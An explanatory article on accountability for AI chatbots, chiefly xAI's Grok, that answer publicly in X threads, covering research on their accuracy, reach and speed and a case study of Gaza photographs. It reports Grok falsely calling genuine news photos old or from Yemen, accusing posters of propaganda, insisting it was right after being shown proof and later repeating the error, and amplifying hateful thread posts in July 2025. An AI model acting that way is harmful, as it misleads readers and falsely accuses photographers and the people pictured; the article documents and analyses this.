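# Accountability for AI chatbots that reply publicly in social media threads

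## How a public reply differs from a private chat

Some AI chatbots answer questions in public. On X, formerly Twitter, a user can mention a chatbot's account in a post, and the chatbot answers in the same thread with a post that anyone can read, link to or copy. Such an answer is a public reply, and the user who prompts it is the asker. The best-known chatbot of this kind is Grok, developed by xAI. Elon Musk, who controls X, also founded xAI, which became part of his space company SpaceX in 2026.

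xAI launched Grok in November 2023, and for more than a year people consulted it mainly in a private chat window. On 7 March 2025, according to Heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, it also began to answer posts in which users tagged it. The change matters for accountability. When a private answer is wrong, the person it misleads is usually the person who asked. A wrong public reply can mislead strangers, and it can attach a false statement to someone who has never used the chatbot. Somebody then has to notice the error and somebody has to correct it, and it is not obvious who that should be.

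### One exchange, step by step

Suppose someone posts a video with a caption that names a city, and another user who doubts the caption replies, "@grok is this true?" According to Indicator, this was the most common message to the bot between March and September 2025. X calls any post with another account's username in its text a mention. The user can put the mention directly under the video, further down in the replies, or at the start of a new thread.

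To get a public reply from Grok, a user needs a public account. Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026) explains that Grok cannot see or answer posts from protected accounts because it replies from an X account that does not follow other users. Since March 2026 the user also has to pay. Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) dates the restriction to 12 March, and Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* suggests that Musk may have wanted to save money or rein in the bot. Even a question that meets these conditions may go unanswered. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, found that Grok replied to about 62% of mentions between August and November 2025.

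How the bot then produces its reply is partly known because xAI publishes the bot's instructions, on a page that now bears the name SpaceXAI. A copy from May 2025, in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), shows that the process had two stages. The first produced an analysis of the post, and the second used that analysis and the asker's question to write the reply. The instructions for the second stage limited the reply to 750 characters and required it to be in the language of the question. They described the analysis as "a first-pass internet search" and called for the reply to express uncertainty where the model was unsure. X explains on its help page that the model determines whether to search public X posts and the web. An answer may therefore rest on recent reporting, on other people's posts, or on nothing more recent than the model's training.

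The surrounding thread also affects the answer. On 8 July 2025, Grok published a series of antisemitic posts. The @grok account later attributed them to several lines in the bot's instructions, in an explanation reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025). One line required the bot to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply. According to the explanation, this led the bot to prioritize agreeing with earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones. xAI was at fault for the wording of the instructions, but users wrote the posts that the bot amplified as a result.

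The reply usually appears within minutes under the bot's name, with its own web address. Other users can like it, repost it, quote it or argue with it. There are too many replies for an editor to read each one first. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* counts about 450,000 posts by Grok from 12 to 15 June 2025. The asker keeps some control over the reply. When Mei and colleagues looked for replies that had disappeared within 48 hours, the asker's question was also gone in most of the cases they checked by hand.

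### Other bots and other platforms

X users tag @AskPerplexity, an account run by the AI search company Perplexity, in the same way and for the same purposes as they tag Grok. The bot can also make videos. Digital Watch's *Perplexity AI bot now makes videos on X* describes eight-second clips, with sound and dialogue, generated from a short prompt.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Threads, has moved more slowly. It had an early warning in April 2024, when a post by its assistant, Meta AI, in a New York parents' group on Facebook described the chatbot as the parent of a disabled and academically gifted child and offered advice on schools, as DW's *Fact check* (2025) recounts. In May 2026 Meta began testing a feature on Threads, its rival to X, that let users tag @meta.ai and receive a public reply. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* lists the first countries as Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico,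 Argentina and Singapore. Some users objected that they could neither opt out nor block the account, according to EMARKETER's *Threads adds Meta AI replies*.

In late July 2026, Meta gave Threads users worldwide a private version of Meta AI in their direct messages. The assistant was already available in private messages on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Fielding's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* (2026). Meta was still testing the public version in a handful of markets, as Ammon News' *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026) reported, and users could by then mute the account or hide its replies under their own posts. Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, instead offers a search tool powered by Perplexity. Users consult it on their own, and it does not join threads, according to Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media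 sources* (2025).

### One post, many answers

Grok writes a new reply each time a user mentions it, based on a new question, a new position in the thread and perhaps new search results. It may therefore publish hundreds of separate answers to what any reader would consider the same question about a video, rather than a single verdict. A fact-checking organisation, by contrast, publishes one article on a claim and amends it if necessary.

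DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics laboratory, documented an extreme case from June 2025. A user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented it as Tel Aviv's, and challenged others to check it with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Some replies denied the destruction and others confirmed it, sometimes within the same minute. Other replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

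People who dislike a chatbot's answer can try for another, then choose which one to display without fabricating anything. The Quint followed a March 2025 argument in which a journalist defended a post comparing two Indian states by replying with a screenshot of Grok's answer to someone else, which seemed to support her. Another user asked Perplexity and got an answer that matched Grok's, but the answer changed when somebody reworded the question. A more detailed prompt revealed that the survey behind the post might not allow the two states to be compared directly.

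A screenshot makes that choice hard to detect, because it cuts the answer off from its question. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of verification requests on X, warns in its classification instructions that the question "is almost always a bare 'is this true?'", so it has its classifier read each question against the post above it. Someone who sees only a picture of the word "yes" and a few sentences of explanation cannot do that. The picture also stays the same if Grok later contradicts itself or the reply disappears. A link at least leads back to the thread, where the reader has some chance of seeing what came afterwards.

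### The same model in private

X offers both public and private answers, which makes the two easy to compare. A user who wants to understand a post can mention @grok and get a reply that everyone can see. Mei and colleagues describe the other option, a button on the post that opens a chat on the user's own screen. The model may make the same mistake either way, but the consequences differ.

| | Private chat | Public reply |
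|---|---|---|
| Audience | The user who asks | Anyone who opens the thread or receives a link or screenshot |
| Persistence | In the user's history until deletion | Online until somebody deletes it; copies survive |
| Who can be harmed | Chiefly the user, and others through what the user does next | Also readers, the author of the questioned post, and people whom the answer names or shows |
| Who can notice an error | Usually the user alone | Any reader, including experts and the people concerned |
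| Who can correct it | The user, by asking again or checking elsewhere | Anyone, by replying; but only the operator can withdraw the statement |

The operator in the last row is the company or person that runs the bot's account. For @grok that is xAI, which can delete the bot's posts. In July 2025 the company said it was removing the antisemitic ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Users have much less power to delete. X lets people delete their private history with Grok and promises to clear it from its systems within 30 days unless security or legal reasons prevent this. Someone whom a public reply describes wrongly in another person's thread has no comparable button. X lets users hide replies, but other accounts can still open a hidden reply and respond to it.

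The person a reply is about may never learn that it exists. X notifies accounts whose usernames appear in a post, but it does not notify someone who is only shown in a photograph or whom Grok refers to by their ordinary name, and that person may not have an X account. So although the reply is public, the person with the best evidence that it is wrong may see it late or not at all.

The harm a public reply causes depends partly on how many people see it, and most replies reach few people. In a sample that Mei and colleagues drew between August and November 2025, the median reply had 20 views after 48 hours. Public replies are still far from private, because a few spread widely and the original post's view count leaves out people who saw a screenshot on another platform. A false statement about a named person can also cause harm with a very small audience, if that audience is the person's employer.

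Public replies have a real advantage over private chats because outsiders can study them. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 questions and answers from March to May 2025 without help from xAI. DFRLab could compare contradictory replies about one video and record when each was posted. Outsiders cannot sample private chats this way, and research on them has relied largely on logs held by developers or volunteered by users. If Grok had given those 312 answers about the airport in separate private chats, each asker would have seen one confident reply and had no reason to suspect that others differed.

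The public record is incomplete, though. Mei and colleagues could retrieve only 85% of their replies again after two days, and Bobek and colleagues had to leave out every exchange in which the question or the answer was no longer available. If embarrassing exchanges are more likely to disappear, such samples will make the bot look better than it was. And when a researcher finds an error months later and publishes a paper about it, the reply remains in the thread uncorrected.

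### Community Notes

X has a separate system for correcting posts, Community Notes, which works on almost the opposite principle. A note is a short text written to correct a misleading post or add missing context. Any user can request one. Registered contributors write the notes, and other contributors rate them as helpful or not. As Bobek and colleagues explain, a note becomes visible to everyone only when contributors with diverse rating histories agree that it helps.

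Unlike a simple vote, the system also requires a note to have support from people who usually disagree with each other. For example, a note correcting a claim about a politician will not be displayed if its only support is two hundred favourable ratings from people who nearly always rate alike. The idea is that a note supported by both camps is less likely to be a partisan attack, though their agreement does not prove that it is true.

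AI has also written notes since September 2025, but it cannot publish them itself. Columbia Journalism Review found one that said Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, even though he was serving his second term when it was written. Human raters kept it off the site. A public reply from Grok with the same mistake would have appeared in the thread immediately, because nobody rates its replies before they are posted.

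That filter delays notes. In the spring of 2025, they typically appeared many hours after Grok had answered, if at all. A note appears on the questioned post itself, where readers can hardly miss it, while Grok's answers are among the replies below. Grok can also use the notes. In the airport case, it began to cite a note within a minute of the first screenshot that shows it, and its answers improved. But some later replies still treated the video as real, and the note did not change the replies Grok had already posted.

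### Who might answer for a reply

Several parties contribute to a public reply, and each can blame another. The developer trains the model and writes its instructions, and only the developer could have changed the lines that xAI blamed in July 2025. X warns on its help page that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information" and encourages users to verify what they receive. Courts in Germany and the United States have begun to consider how far such a warning protects a company. The warning is addressed to people who choose to use Grok, which the subject of a false reply did not do.

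The platform hosts the reply, shows it to readers and sets the rules on who may ask. The distinction between platform and developer matters for @AskPerplexity, where one company produces the answer and another hosts it. It can be easy to overlook in Grok's case, because the developer and platform have the same owner.

There would be no reply without the asker, but people ask for very different reasons. Someone who sincerely wants to know whether a video is real has done what a careful reader should do. Bobek and colleagues also recorded a few hostile requests, such as one to make a person in a picture "bald and obese", where the asker chose both the target and the insult.

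The person whose post is questioned may be the source of a falsehood or the victim of one. The uploader of the airport video was a source, and used the invitation to check it as a sort of guarantee. But if a photographer posts a genuine picture with a correct caption and Grok calls it old or fake, Grok's reply is a false accusation displayed under honest work.

The last group is the people who pass the answer on. They did not write it and may believe it, but they decide to take it out of the thread, often after seeing the other answers there.

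## What large samples of replies show

The thread about the wrecked airport shows how badly Grok can do, but to estimate how often it does that badly, researchers need replies that nobody picked for being wrong. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered all English-language fact-checking requests that X users addressed to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025, and compared some of the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Bobek and colleagues took a random sample of Grok's replies in all languages from 7 March to 28 May 2025, and measured what people asked for, how fast Grok answered and how many people saw the answers. They did not judge accuracy.

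### What people ask for

The count of requests has changed as Renault's group revised its work. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reported an estimate of almost 1.4 million, including 447,083 posts that asked Grok the standard question. The February 2026 version has 1,671,841 requests. According to *Fact-check?*, a September 2026 version has 1,555,275, with a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and Lin and Pennycook as additional authors. No fact-checking organisation handles anywhere near as many requests, whichever count is best.

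Most people who tag the bots want something other than a fact-check, however. In the February version, fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies some 22 million interactions in about eight months. Bobek and colleagues put the share of verification requests at 17.8%, more than twice as high. The two percentages do not measure the same thing, because Bobek and colleagues had a language model sort questions in every language by purpose, and covered only Grok's first weeks in public threads. The model's labels are also approximate. When compared with two research assistants' labels for 500 of the exchanges, they scored 0.767 on average, where guessing would score 0.5.

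Requests for information were the largest category in Bobek and colleagues' sample, at 36.6%. Another 12.5% of askers wanted an opinion or material to use in an argument, 9.9% wanted a joke, and 4.4% wanted a post explained, summarized or translated. Harassment accounted for 0.4%. The distinction between verification and information matters less for accountability than for classification. One example of an information request is "Who is in this picture?", and a wrong answer can misidentify someone. A study of fact-checks alone would probably miss such errors.

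English accounted for 48.9% of the questions, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic. Renault and colleagues' accuracy figures therefore leave out more than half of what people ask Grok.

Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of the users in their sample had asked Grok only once, and they describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". The true share of one-time users is presumably lower, because they sampled replies rather than people, and someone who asked five times that spring could easily appear only once. Still, many askers will have had little chance to learn where the bot goes wrong.

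### Who asks which bot

People's choice of bot depends partly on their politics. Rand, one of Renault's co-authors, wrote on Bluesky that the February results showed Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. In the September version, people who ask Grok still lean Republican and those who ask Perplexity still lean Democratic.

Republican and Democratic users both asked more often about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to have their posts questioned. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. This is evidence against the suspicion that Grok takes its owner's side in politics, at least in its 2025 replies. It is weaker evidence that Republicans' posts are less accurate, because users chose which posts to question. If people mostly challenge the wildest posts from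 one party and a broader mix from the other, the bots' verdicts will differ even if the parties' posts are equally reliable overall.

### Agreement with fact-checkers

For the September version, three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. These numbers replace the February ones, which other researchers, including Bobek and colleagues, have quoted.

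| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The revision changes the conclusion. In the February version, Grok trailed the professionals by 9.5 percentage points, a statistically significant gap. Perplexity did only slightly better than Grok, at 57.7%. In the September revision, Grok's gap was 1.4 points. More than half of the narrowing occurred because the fact-checkers in the larger sample agreed with each other less. With 188 posts, chance could move Grok's score by about seven points in either direction, so a difference of 1.4 points means very little.

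Two fact-checkers can give a post different verdicts without either being wrong, so 57.9% agreement does not imply 42.1% error. Suppose two checkers rate ten posts. They agree on six, where the evidence is plain. The other four contain real quotations that somebody has cut short. One checker calls these "false" and the other calls them "misleading", so their agreement is only 60%.

A bot given the same ten posts might get the six plain ones right and call the four clipped quotations "partly true", a label that neither checker used. It would agree with each checker 60% of the time without making a clear mistake. A worse bot could get the same score if it got two of the plain posts wrong but agreed with one checker on two of the clipped quotations and with the other checker on the other two. It would have told two askers that something true was false, or the reverse.

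The September result supports only the claim that Grok-3 disagreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they disagreed with each other. Its disagreements may still have been more harmful than theirs. To judge that, one would want to know how often Grok-3 rated a claim true when every fact-checker rated it false, and how often it did the opposite.

In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both bots had rated. On 13.6% of the posts, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, they differed more mildly. At least one bot must be wrong when one says true and the other says false, so at least 6.8% of all their verdicts on the shared posts were wrong. The real figure is higher if the bots sometimes made the same mistake. However, these posts may have been harder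 than average, since somebody had thought it worth consulting both bots.

A reader who checks one bot's verdict by asking the other will often get a different answer, and even when the bots agree, they may be relying on the same bad source.

### The same developer's model without the thread

Software developers can query xAI's models through a programming interface (API), using their own instructions and without a surrounding thread. Rand reported that when the researchers used Grok-4 this way on the February sample of 100 posts, it agreed with fact-checkers 64% of the time. This matched the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other and was more than nine percentage points higher than the public bot's rate.

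There are several possible reasons, and the comparison does not show which of them apply. Grok-4 appeared only in July 2025, so an older model wrote many of the public replies. The public bot also has to work with what is in the thread, and it follows instructions about length and tone that a researcher can leave out. Timing may also matter, because people in the thread want an answer while a story is still developing, whereas researchers who return to the post later can use what journalists have published since.

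The explanations have different consequences for xAI. If the newer model made the difference, the public bot should have improved when xAI upgraded it. If hindsight made the difference, no operator could do much except have the bot say more often that it is too early to tell. But if the instructions or the format made the bot less accurate, xAI chose them and could change them without building a better model, so it would be hard for the company to describe the extra errors as an unavoidable limit of the technology. The September figures make the question less pressing, since they leave a much smaller shortfall to explain.

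### How many people see a reply

The typical public reply reaches few people, although concern about such replies usually assumes that they reach many. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Later in 2025, Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 views. Nearly 80% of the questions were replies in existing threads, where casual readers seldom look. Bobek and colleagues conclude that the bot may mainly serve the person who asks, much as a private chat would, and do little to inform the wider public.

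That conclusion fits the typical reply better than it fits the system as a whole, because a median does not reflect the size of the largest audiences. If 999 replies had 44 views each and one had 500,000, the median would be 44, but the one popular reply would account for 92% of all views. Bobek and colleagues' data have a long tail of this general kind, with a small number of replies that drew far more attention than the rest.

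Replies that get few views each can still reach a large audience in total. DFRLab counted about 450,000 posts by Grok in four days of June 2025. If the median was 44 views then too, half of those posts had at least 44 views each, which makes almost ten million views at a minimum. The number of readers would be lower, because some people will have seen several replies.

Requests also concentrate on particular posts. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* introduced a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most English-language requests. The dashboard shows each post's number of requests, Grok's median answer and any Community Notes. According to the article, Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but readers should not trust it for a single verdict on "fast moving news stories and conflict imagery". Both judgements can hold because researchers can average over thousands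 of replies, while a person in a thread usually sees one.

Because views are spread unevenly across replies, it would be worthwhile to check only the most viewed ones. X counts the views of each reply, so an xAI employee could review those that pass, say, 10,000. This would cover a large part of the public's exposure to errors at modest cost. It would not help someone falsely accused in a reply that 44 people see, so it could supplement a complaints procedure but not replace one.

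### Speed

Grok's clearest advantage is speed. *Fact-check?* reports that Grok's median response time fell from 2.68 minutes in spring 2025 to 59 seconds in January and February 2026. For posts that eventually displayed a Community Note, the first note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. In 85.7% of these cases, someone had called on Grok before the note was visible.

Grok cannot reply until someone tags it, though. Requests for verification came a median of 6.03 hours after the questioned post, later than any other kind of request, while jokes came after about a quarter of an hour. Users took more than a hundred times as long to ask for verification as Grok took to answer, so making Grok faster would hardly help the people who saw a false post in its first few hours. The 21-hour figure also doesn't apply to most questioned posts. Only 2.23% of the posts that users asked Grok to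 verify ever got a displayed note, so the great majority had no later correction of this kind to compare with Grok's reply.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's arrival in threads to project participation in Community Notes without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. However, Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users tagged Grok under a post and that post's chances of getting a note request or a displayed note.

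Both findings can be true. People may lose interest in the notes programme as a whole without specifically avoiding posts that Grok has answered. A projection like this cannot rule out other causes in the same months. Renault and colleagues also noticed a decline, but say they have no evidence that Grok caused it. If Grok did cause it, the harm would go beyond the missing notes, because Grok uses notes when it answers.

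### What a reply does to its readers' beliefs

Renault and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,592 American adults to test whether the bots' verdicts change people's beliefs. They preregistered it, fixing their plan before seeing the results so that they could not choose whichever analysis looked best. Participants who saw a fact-check from a chatbot moved their beliefs towards its verdict. Their beliefs became more accurate overall, and the effect was about as large as in studies of professional fact-checking.

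The gain in accuracy, which depends on the bot being right about the post, is impressive for a reply that costs almost nothing and arrives within minutes. It also means a wrong verdict is likely to do real harm. People who move towards a correct answer because it sounds well informed have no obvious reason to resist an incorrect one in the same style.

The researchers told some participants which chatbot had written the fact-check. When they named Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to the same kind of text, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. Rand adds that trust in Grok is highly polarized. Naming Grok is the more realistic condition for X, where its name appears above every reply. The average effect on beliefs may therefore overstate Grok's effect on readers who distrust it.

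Similar reactions occur with other chatbots. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. The chatbot persuaded people less when the researchers had first described it as biased against their party. Politicians and commentators could therefore weaken a bot's corrections by attacking its reputation, fairly or not. An operator can also undermine its own bot. Each time xAI's owner argues with Grok's politics in public, or Grok publishes something extreme, people on one side have a new reason to ignore its next correction.

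The experiment also ensured that people saw the fact-check, which X does not do. Bots that can match professional fact-checks in the laboratory may therefore correct few people in practice. A post with a million views may have a reply from Grok that only 44 people have seen. Even if all 44 changed their minds, the effect on the post's audience would be negligible.

### Citing Grok in an argument

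Some users cite Grok because they would rather not correct a stranger themselves. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, examined whether this spares them abuse. The study compared 100 replies that corrected misinformation on five heated topics. Users relied on Grok for the correction in 50 of them and made it directly in the other 50. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the corrections through Grok had.

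A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. Caramancion observed existing replies and did not randomly assign people to cite Grok or speak for themselves. People who turn to a bot may be more polite to begin with, or less eager to continue the argument. Their corrections may also have had fewer readers, and so fewer people who could respond with insults. The study's chi-square test compares the raw counts and does not adjust for any of these factors. Zero attacks in 50 cases is also compatible with a true rate of around 6%. Finding the cause would require an experiment in which volunteers post the same corrections under comparable posts, with the ones that cite Grok chosen at random.

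Fewer insults do not mean that more people accept the correction. The other side may stay calm because it does not take the bot seriously, or because there is no person to be angry with. The second possibility has a drawback for accountability. Someone who writes "this is false, and here is the source" can be embarrassed if the source does not support the claim, but someone who tags Grok has only asked a question, so nobody in the thread has put their name to the answer if it is wrong.

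### Private chatbots in 2026

Someone who does not know how chatbots perform in private might think Grok's public replies in 2025 were unusually poor or unusually good. Audits from 2026 provide some context, although none of them used the same questions or scoring.

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, tested six models on practical questions about voting in the American elections of November 2026. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3 did so 66% of the time, close to the rates for Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark. Across all the models, 12% of answers could have seriously misled a voter, and another 16% were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline.

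Grok's 66% does not show that it had improved by eight points since the replies that Renault and colleagues studied, because ISD marked answers down for omissions and asked about matters on which election offices publish the correct answer. Fact-checkers who rate viral posts have no such published answers to check against. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) took their correct answers from news reports. Over two weeks in February 2026, they put 2,100 factual questions to six chatbots, including Grok 4, drawing the questions from same-day reporting by six BBC regional services. Tests of this type can measure error directly because they leave out the disputed, half-true posts that make up much of what people bring to Grok.

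Results also depend heavily on how an auditor selects the claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots in January, including Grok and Perplexity, on ten false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked these stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims, and foreign propaganda that journalists have already exposed may be easier to debunk, so the better results in August may not reflect rapid progress since January.

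These audits offer little evidence that public bots are uniquely unreliable. Private chatbots also make many errors, though the better ones show that xAI had room to improve. The material a chatbot reads before answering seems to matter at least as much as which chatbot it is. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims already rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models did poorly from memory, and web search helped some more than others. They did best when the researchers gave them relevant evidence from a curated collection. Most of the claims were old, and the researchers warn that results on breaking news could be worse. X users who want a post verified typically ask Grok about six hours after it appears, when such evidence may not yet exist.

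## Photographs from Gaza, summer 2025

In late July and early August 2025, X users asked Grok about photographs of hungry children that professional photographers had taken in Gaza days earlier. The archives of the photographers' news agencies recorded who took each picture, where and when, so the evidence needed to check them already existed. Grok told the users that the pictures were years old and came from Iraq or Yemen. Each reply was a false denial, meaning that it called a genuine, correctly captioned image old, fake or from somewhere else.

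Grok's replies appeared during an argument about whether people in Gaza were starving. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said there was no starvation there, while the World Health Organization had counted 63 deaths from malnutrition in July alone. Anyone who believed Grok had reason to think that newspapers and politicians were passing off photographs from another country as photographs from Gaza.

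### A girl at a food kitchen

On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana photographed a crowd at a community kitchen in Gaza City for the Associated Press (AP). One picture, of a distraught girl pleading for food, made front pages around the world. The next day an X account posted it with a correct description. The post got more than five million views, and users asked Grok to check it.

Grok's replies described the girl as a Yazidi, a member of a religious minority that the Islamic State group attacked in northern Iraq in 2014, but they differed on the details. DW's *Fact check* quoted one that gave the date as 10 August 2014 and placed the girl on a truck near Mount Sinjar. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025), written for the Australian news agency AAP, reported another that gave 11 August and credited Rodi Said, a Reuters photographer. A Facebook post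 that tagged Grok and repeated the story gave a third date, 13 August, and the location as a border crossing. If Grok had found an actual caption, the date should have stayed the same.

The story was partly true, in that Said did photograph fleeing Yazidis in 2014, and one of his pictures shows a girl of about the same age with similar features. AAP found no picture of his that matched Hana's. But a sceptical reader who looked up Said's name would have found real photographs of Yazidi refugees and might have taken them as confirmation.

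One user asked Grok whether the picture was from 2014 and whether the account that posted it was a propagandist. Grok said the picture was from 2014, citing "multiple fact-checks", and wrote that the post aligned with "propaganda tactics", though it called the intent unclear. It had accused someone of spreading misinformation for posting a genuine picture with a correct description. Other users repeated the claim and cited Grok as evidence.

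### Yazan Abu Ful

Jehad Alshrafi, also of AP, photographed two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful and his mother at their home in Gaza's Shati refugee camp on 23 July. The captions in the Associated Press's *'Worst-case scenario of famine' is happening in Gaza, food crisis experts say* (2025) give their names, the camp and the date. US senator Bernie Sanders posted two of the pictures to rebut Netanyahu. A user asked Grok what year the pictures were from, and it replied that they showed children in a hospital in Hodeidah, Yemen, in 2016.

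Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, found Grok's false claim that the images were from Yemen on Facebook and other platforms as well. According to Combs (2025), in *Incorrect Grok answers amid Gaza devastation show risks of blindly trusting AI*, hundreds of people reposted it and at first drowned out the users who had found the true source. When some of those users explained the mistake to Grok, it repeated the claim and said it was "committed to facts, not any agenda", but it later posted an apology. DW found that Grok had made the same claim in French.

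On 24 July, the French daily Libération ran a photograph of Yazan on its front page, taken by Omar al-Qattaa of the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). Social media users accused the newspaper of using an old picture from Yemen. In *Grok, is that Gaza?*, written for AFP, Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) attribute the accusation to Grok's mistake.

Lusa's *Starvation in Gaza driving misinformation on social media, press* (2025) describes a case in which a person made the claim first and Grok then confirmed it. The commentator Helena Ferro Gouveia told the Portuguese news agency that she had placed another picture of Yazan in Yemen because of a post by a journalist at the German newspaper Bild, which Grok had then validated. Grok may have found the rumour in a search of X and repeated it to people who were trying to check it, who would then think they had two sources when they had only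 one.

Ferro Gouveia acknowledged that her original source might have been wrong. She also suggested that people investigate the photographer, who worked for the Turkish agency Anadolu, partly because his name includes "Jihad", an ordinary Arabic given name. Libération's fact-checkers had to publish an explanation of where their own front page came from.

Yazan, the boy in the pictures, reportedly has a genetic disease as well as malnutrition. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* summarizes a Belgian investigation in which medical experts thought that the thinness of the children in such photographs probably had both causes. Editors can reasonably disagree about how much of this belongs in a caption, but people who think the boy lived in Yemen nine years ago will not consider that question.

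### Mariam Dawwas

On 2 August, al-Qattaa photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Her mother told AFP that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of the French parliament, posted the picture the next day. Grok's replies to users who asked about the picture identified the girl as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni who died in 2018, and users accused Caron of spreading disinformation.

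Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (2025) reports that when Caron objected, Grok first invited him to submit examples of false news it might have spread. When he supplied proof of the picture's source, it replied that its first answer had been correct and that the proof concerned "a different photo". It eventually acknowledged the mistake, but the next day it was telling other users that the girl was from Yemen.

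Caron had an audience and could answer his accusers, but the girl in the picture was in a much weaker position. Grok had misidentified her as a child who had died, and her real name was the detail most likely to help someone check her story.

### Why the corrections did not last

AAP recorded when Grok changed its answer about Hana's picture. At 2.59 am on 28 July, after other users had objected and added context notes, Grok wrote that the picture was genuine, that Hana had taken it in Gaza City two days earlier, and that no match from 2014 existed. At 9.18 am on 29 July, Grok wrote that the picture was "confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS".

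A chatbot does not retain a correction from one conversation to the next unless its developer has built a way for it to do so. Its training stays fixed while it answers questions, so Grok could take account of the objections only where they were part of the thread or turned up in a search. Someone asking in another thread presented the same picture to the same model without those objections. As the technology ethicist Louis de Diesbach told Orsini and Mahieddine, telling a chatbot that it is wrong changes neither its training data nor its later fine-tuning.

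Because Grok's replies are public, a search can bring a correction from one thread into another. It can bring in the original error just as easily, and copies of a popular wrong answer will usually outnumber a single reply in which Grok corrects itself. xAI could have dealt with this without retraining the model by storing a digital fingerprint of each disputed picture with the agency's caption, and supplying the caption whenever somebody asked about that picture again.

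### How a chatbot gets from Gaza to Yemen

xAI has not published the steps behind these replies, and X did not answer AAP's questions. The best evidence about how such mistakes arise comes from other chatbots. In the summer of 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave press photographs to several of them and examined how they searched. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that they generally described the picture to themselves in words and then searched for those words.

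The same description can fit many photographs. One ChatGPT model mistook a photograph of a kitchen in Morocco, wrecked by the earthquake of September 2023, for one of a kitchen in Ukraine hit by shelling. Both photographs showed a partly collapsed ceiling. Similarly, "an emaciated child in its mother's arms" describes the photographs of Yazan and Mariam, as well as many from the famine in Yemen. Those older photographs had been online for years, with captions and articles that a model could learn from. A photograph taken last week cannot be in the training data of a model already in use, so unless a search finds that exact photograph, the model will most likely link it to an older event.

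The same thing seems to have happened with a photograph of Pope Leo XIV taken in May 2025. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test misidentified him as one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and so got the date wrong too.

Claims that an old picture has resurfaced are often true, which makes this sort of guess more plausible. The Jewish Chronicle reported that in August 2025 the Turkish broadcaster TRT World illustrated a social media post about hunger in Gaza with a photograph that really was from Hodeidah in 2016. A model's training data will include many fact-checks of the form "this picture is from there, not here", and the model can produce such a sentence without checking anything. Adam Berry of the University of Technology Sydney suspects that Grok does this. De Diesbach thinks a chatbot would more typically answer that such a picture could have come from Gaza, Yemen or almost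 any other country with a famine. That answer would have been unhelpful, but it would have contained no accusation.

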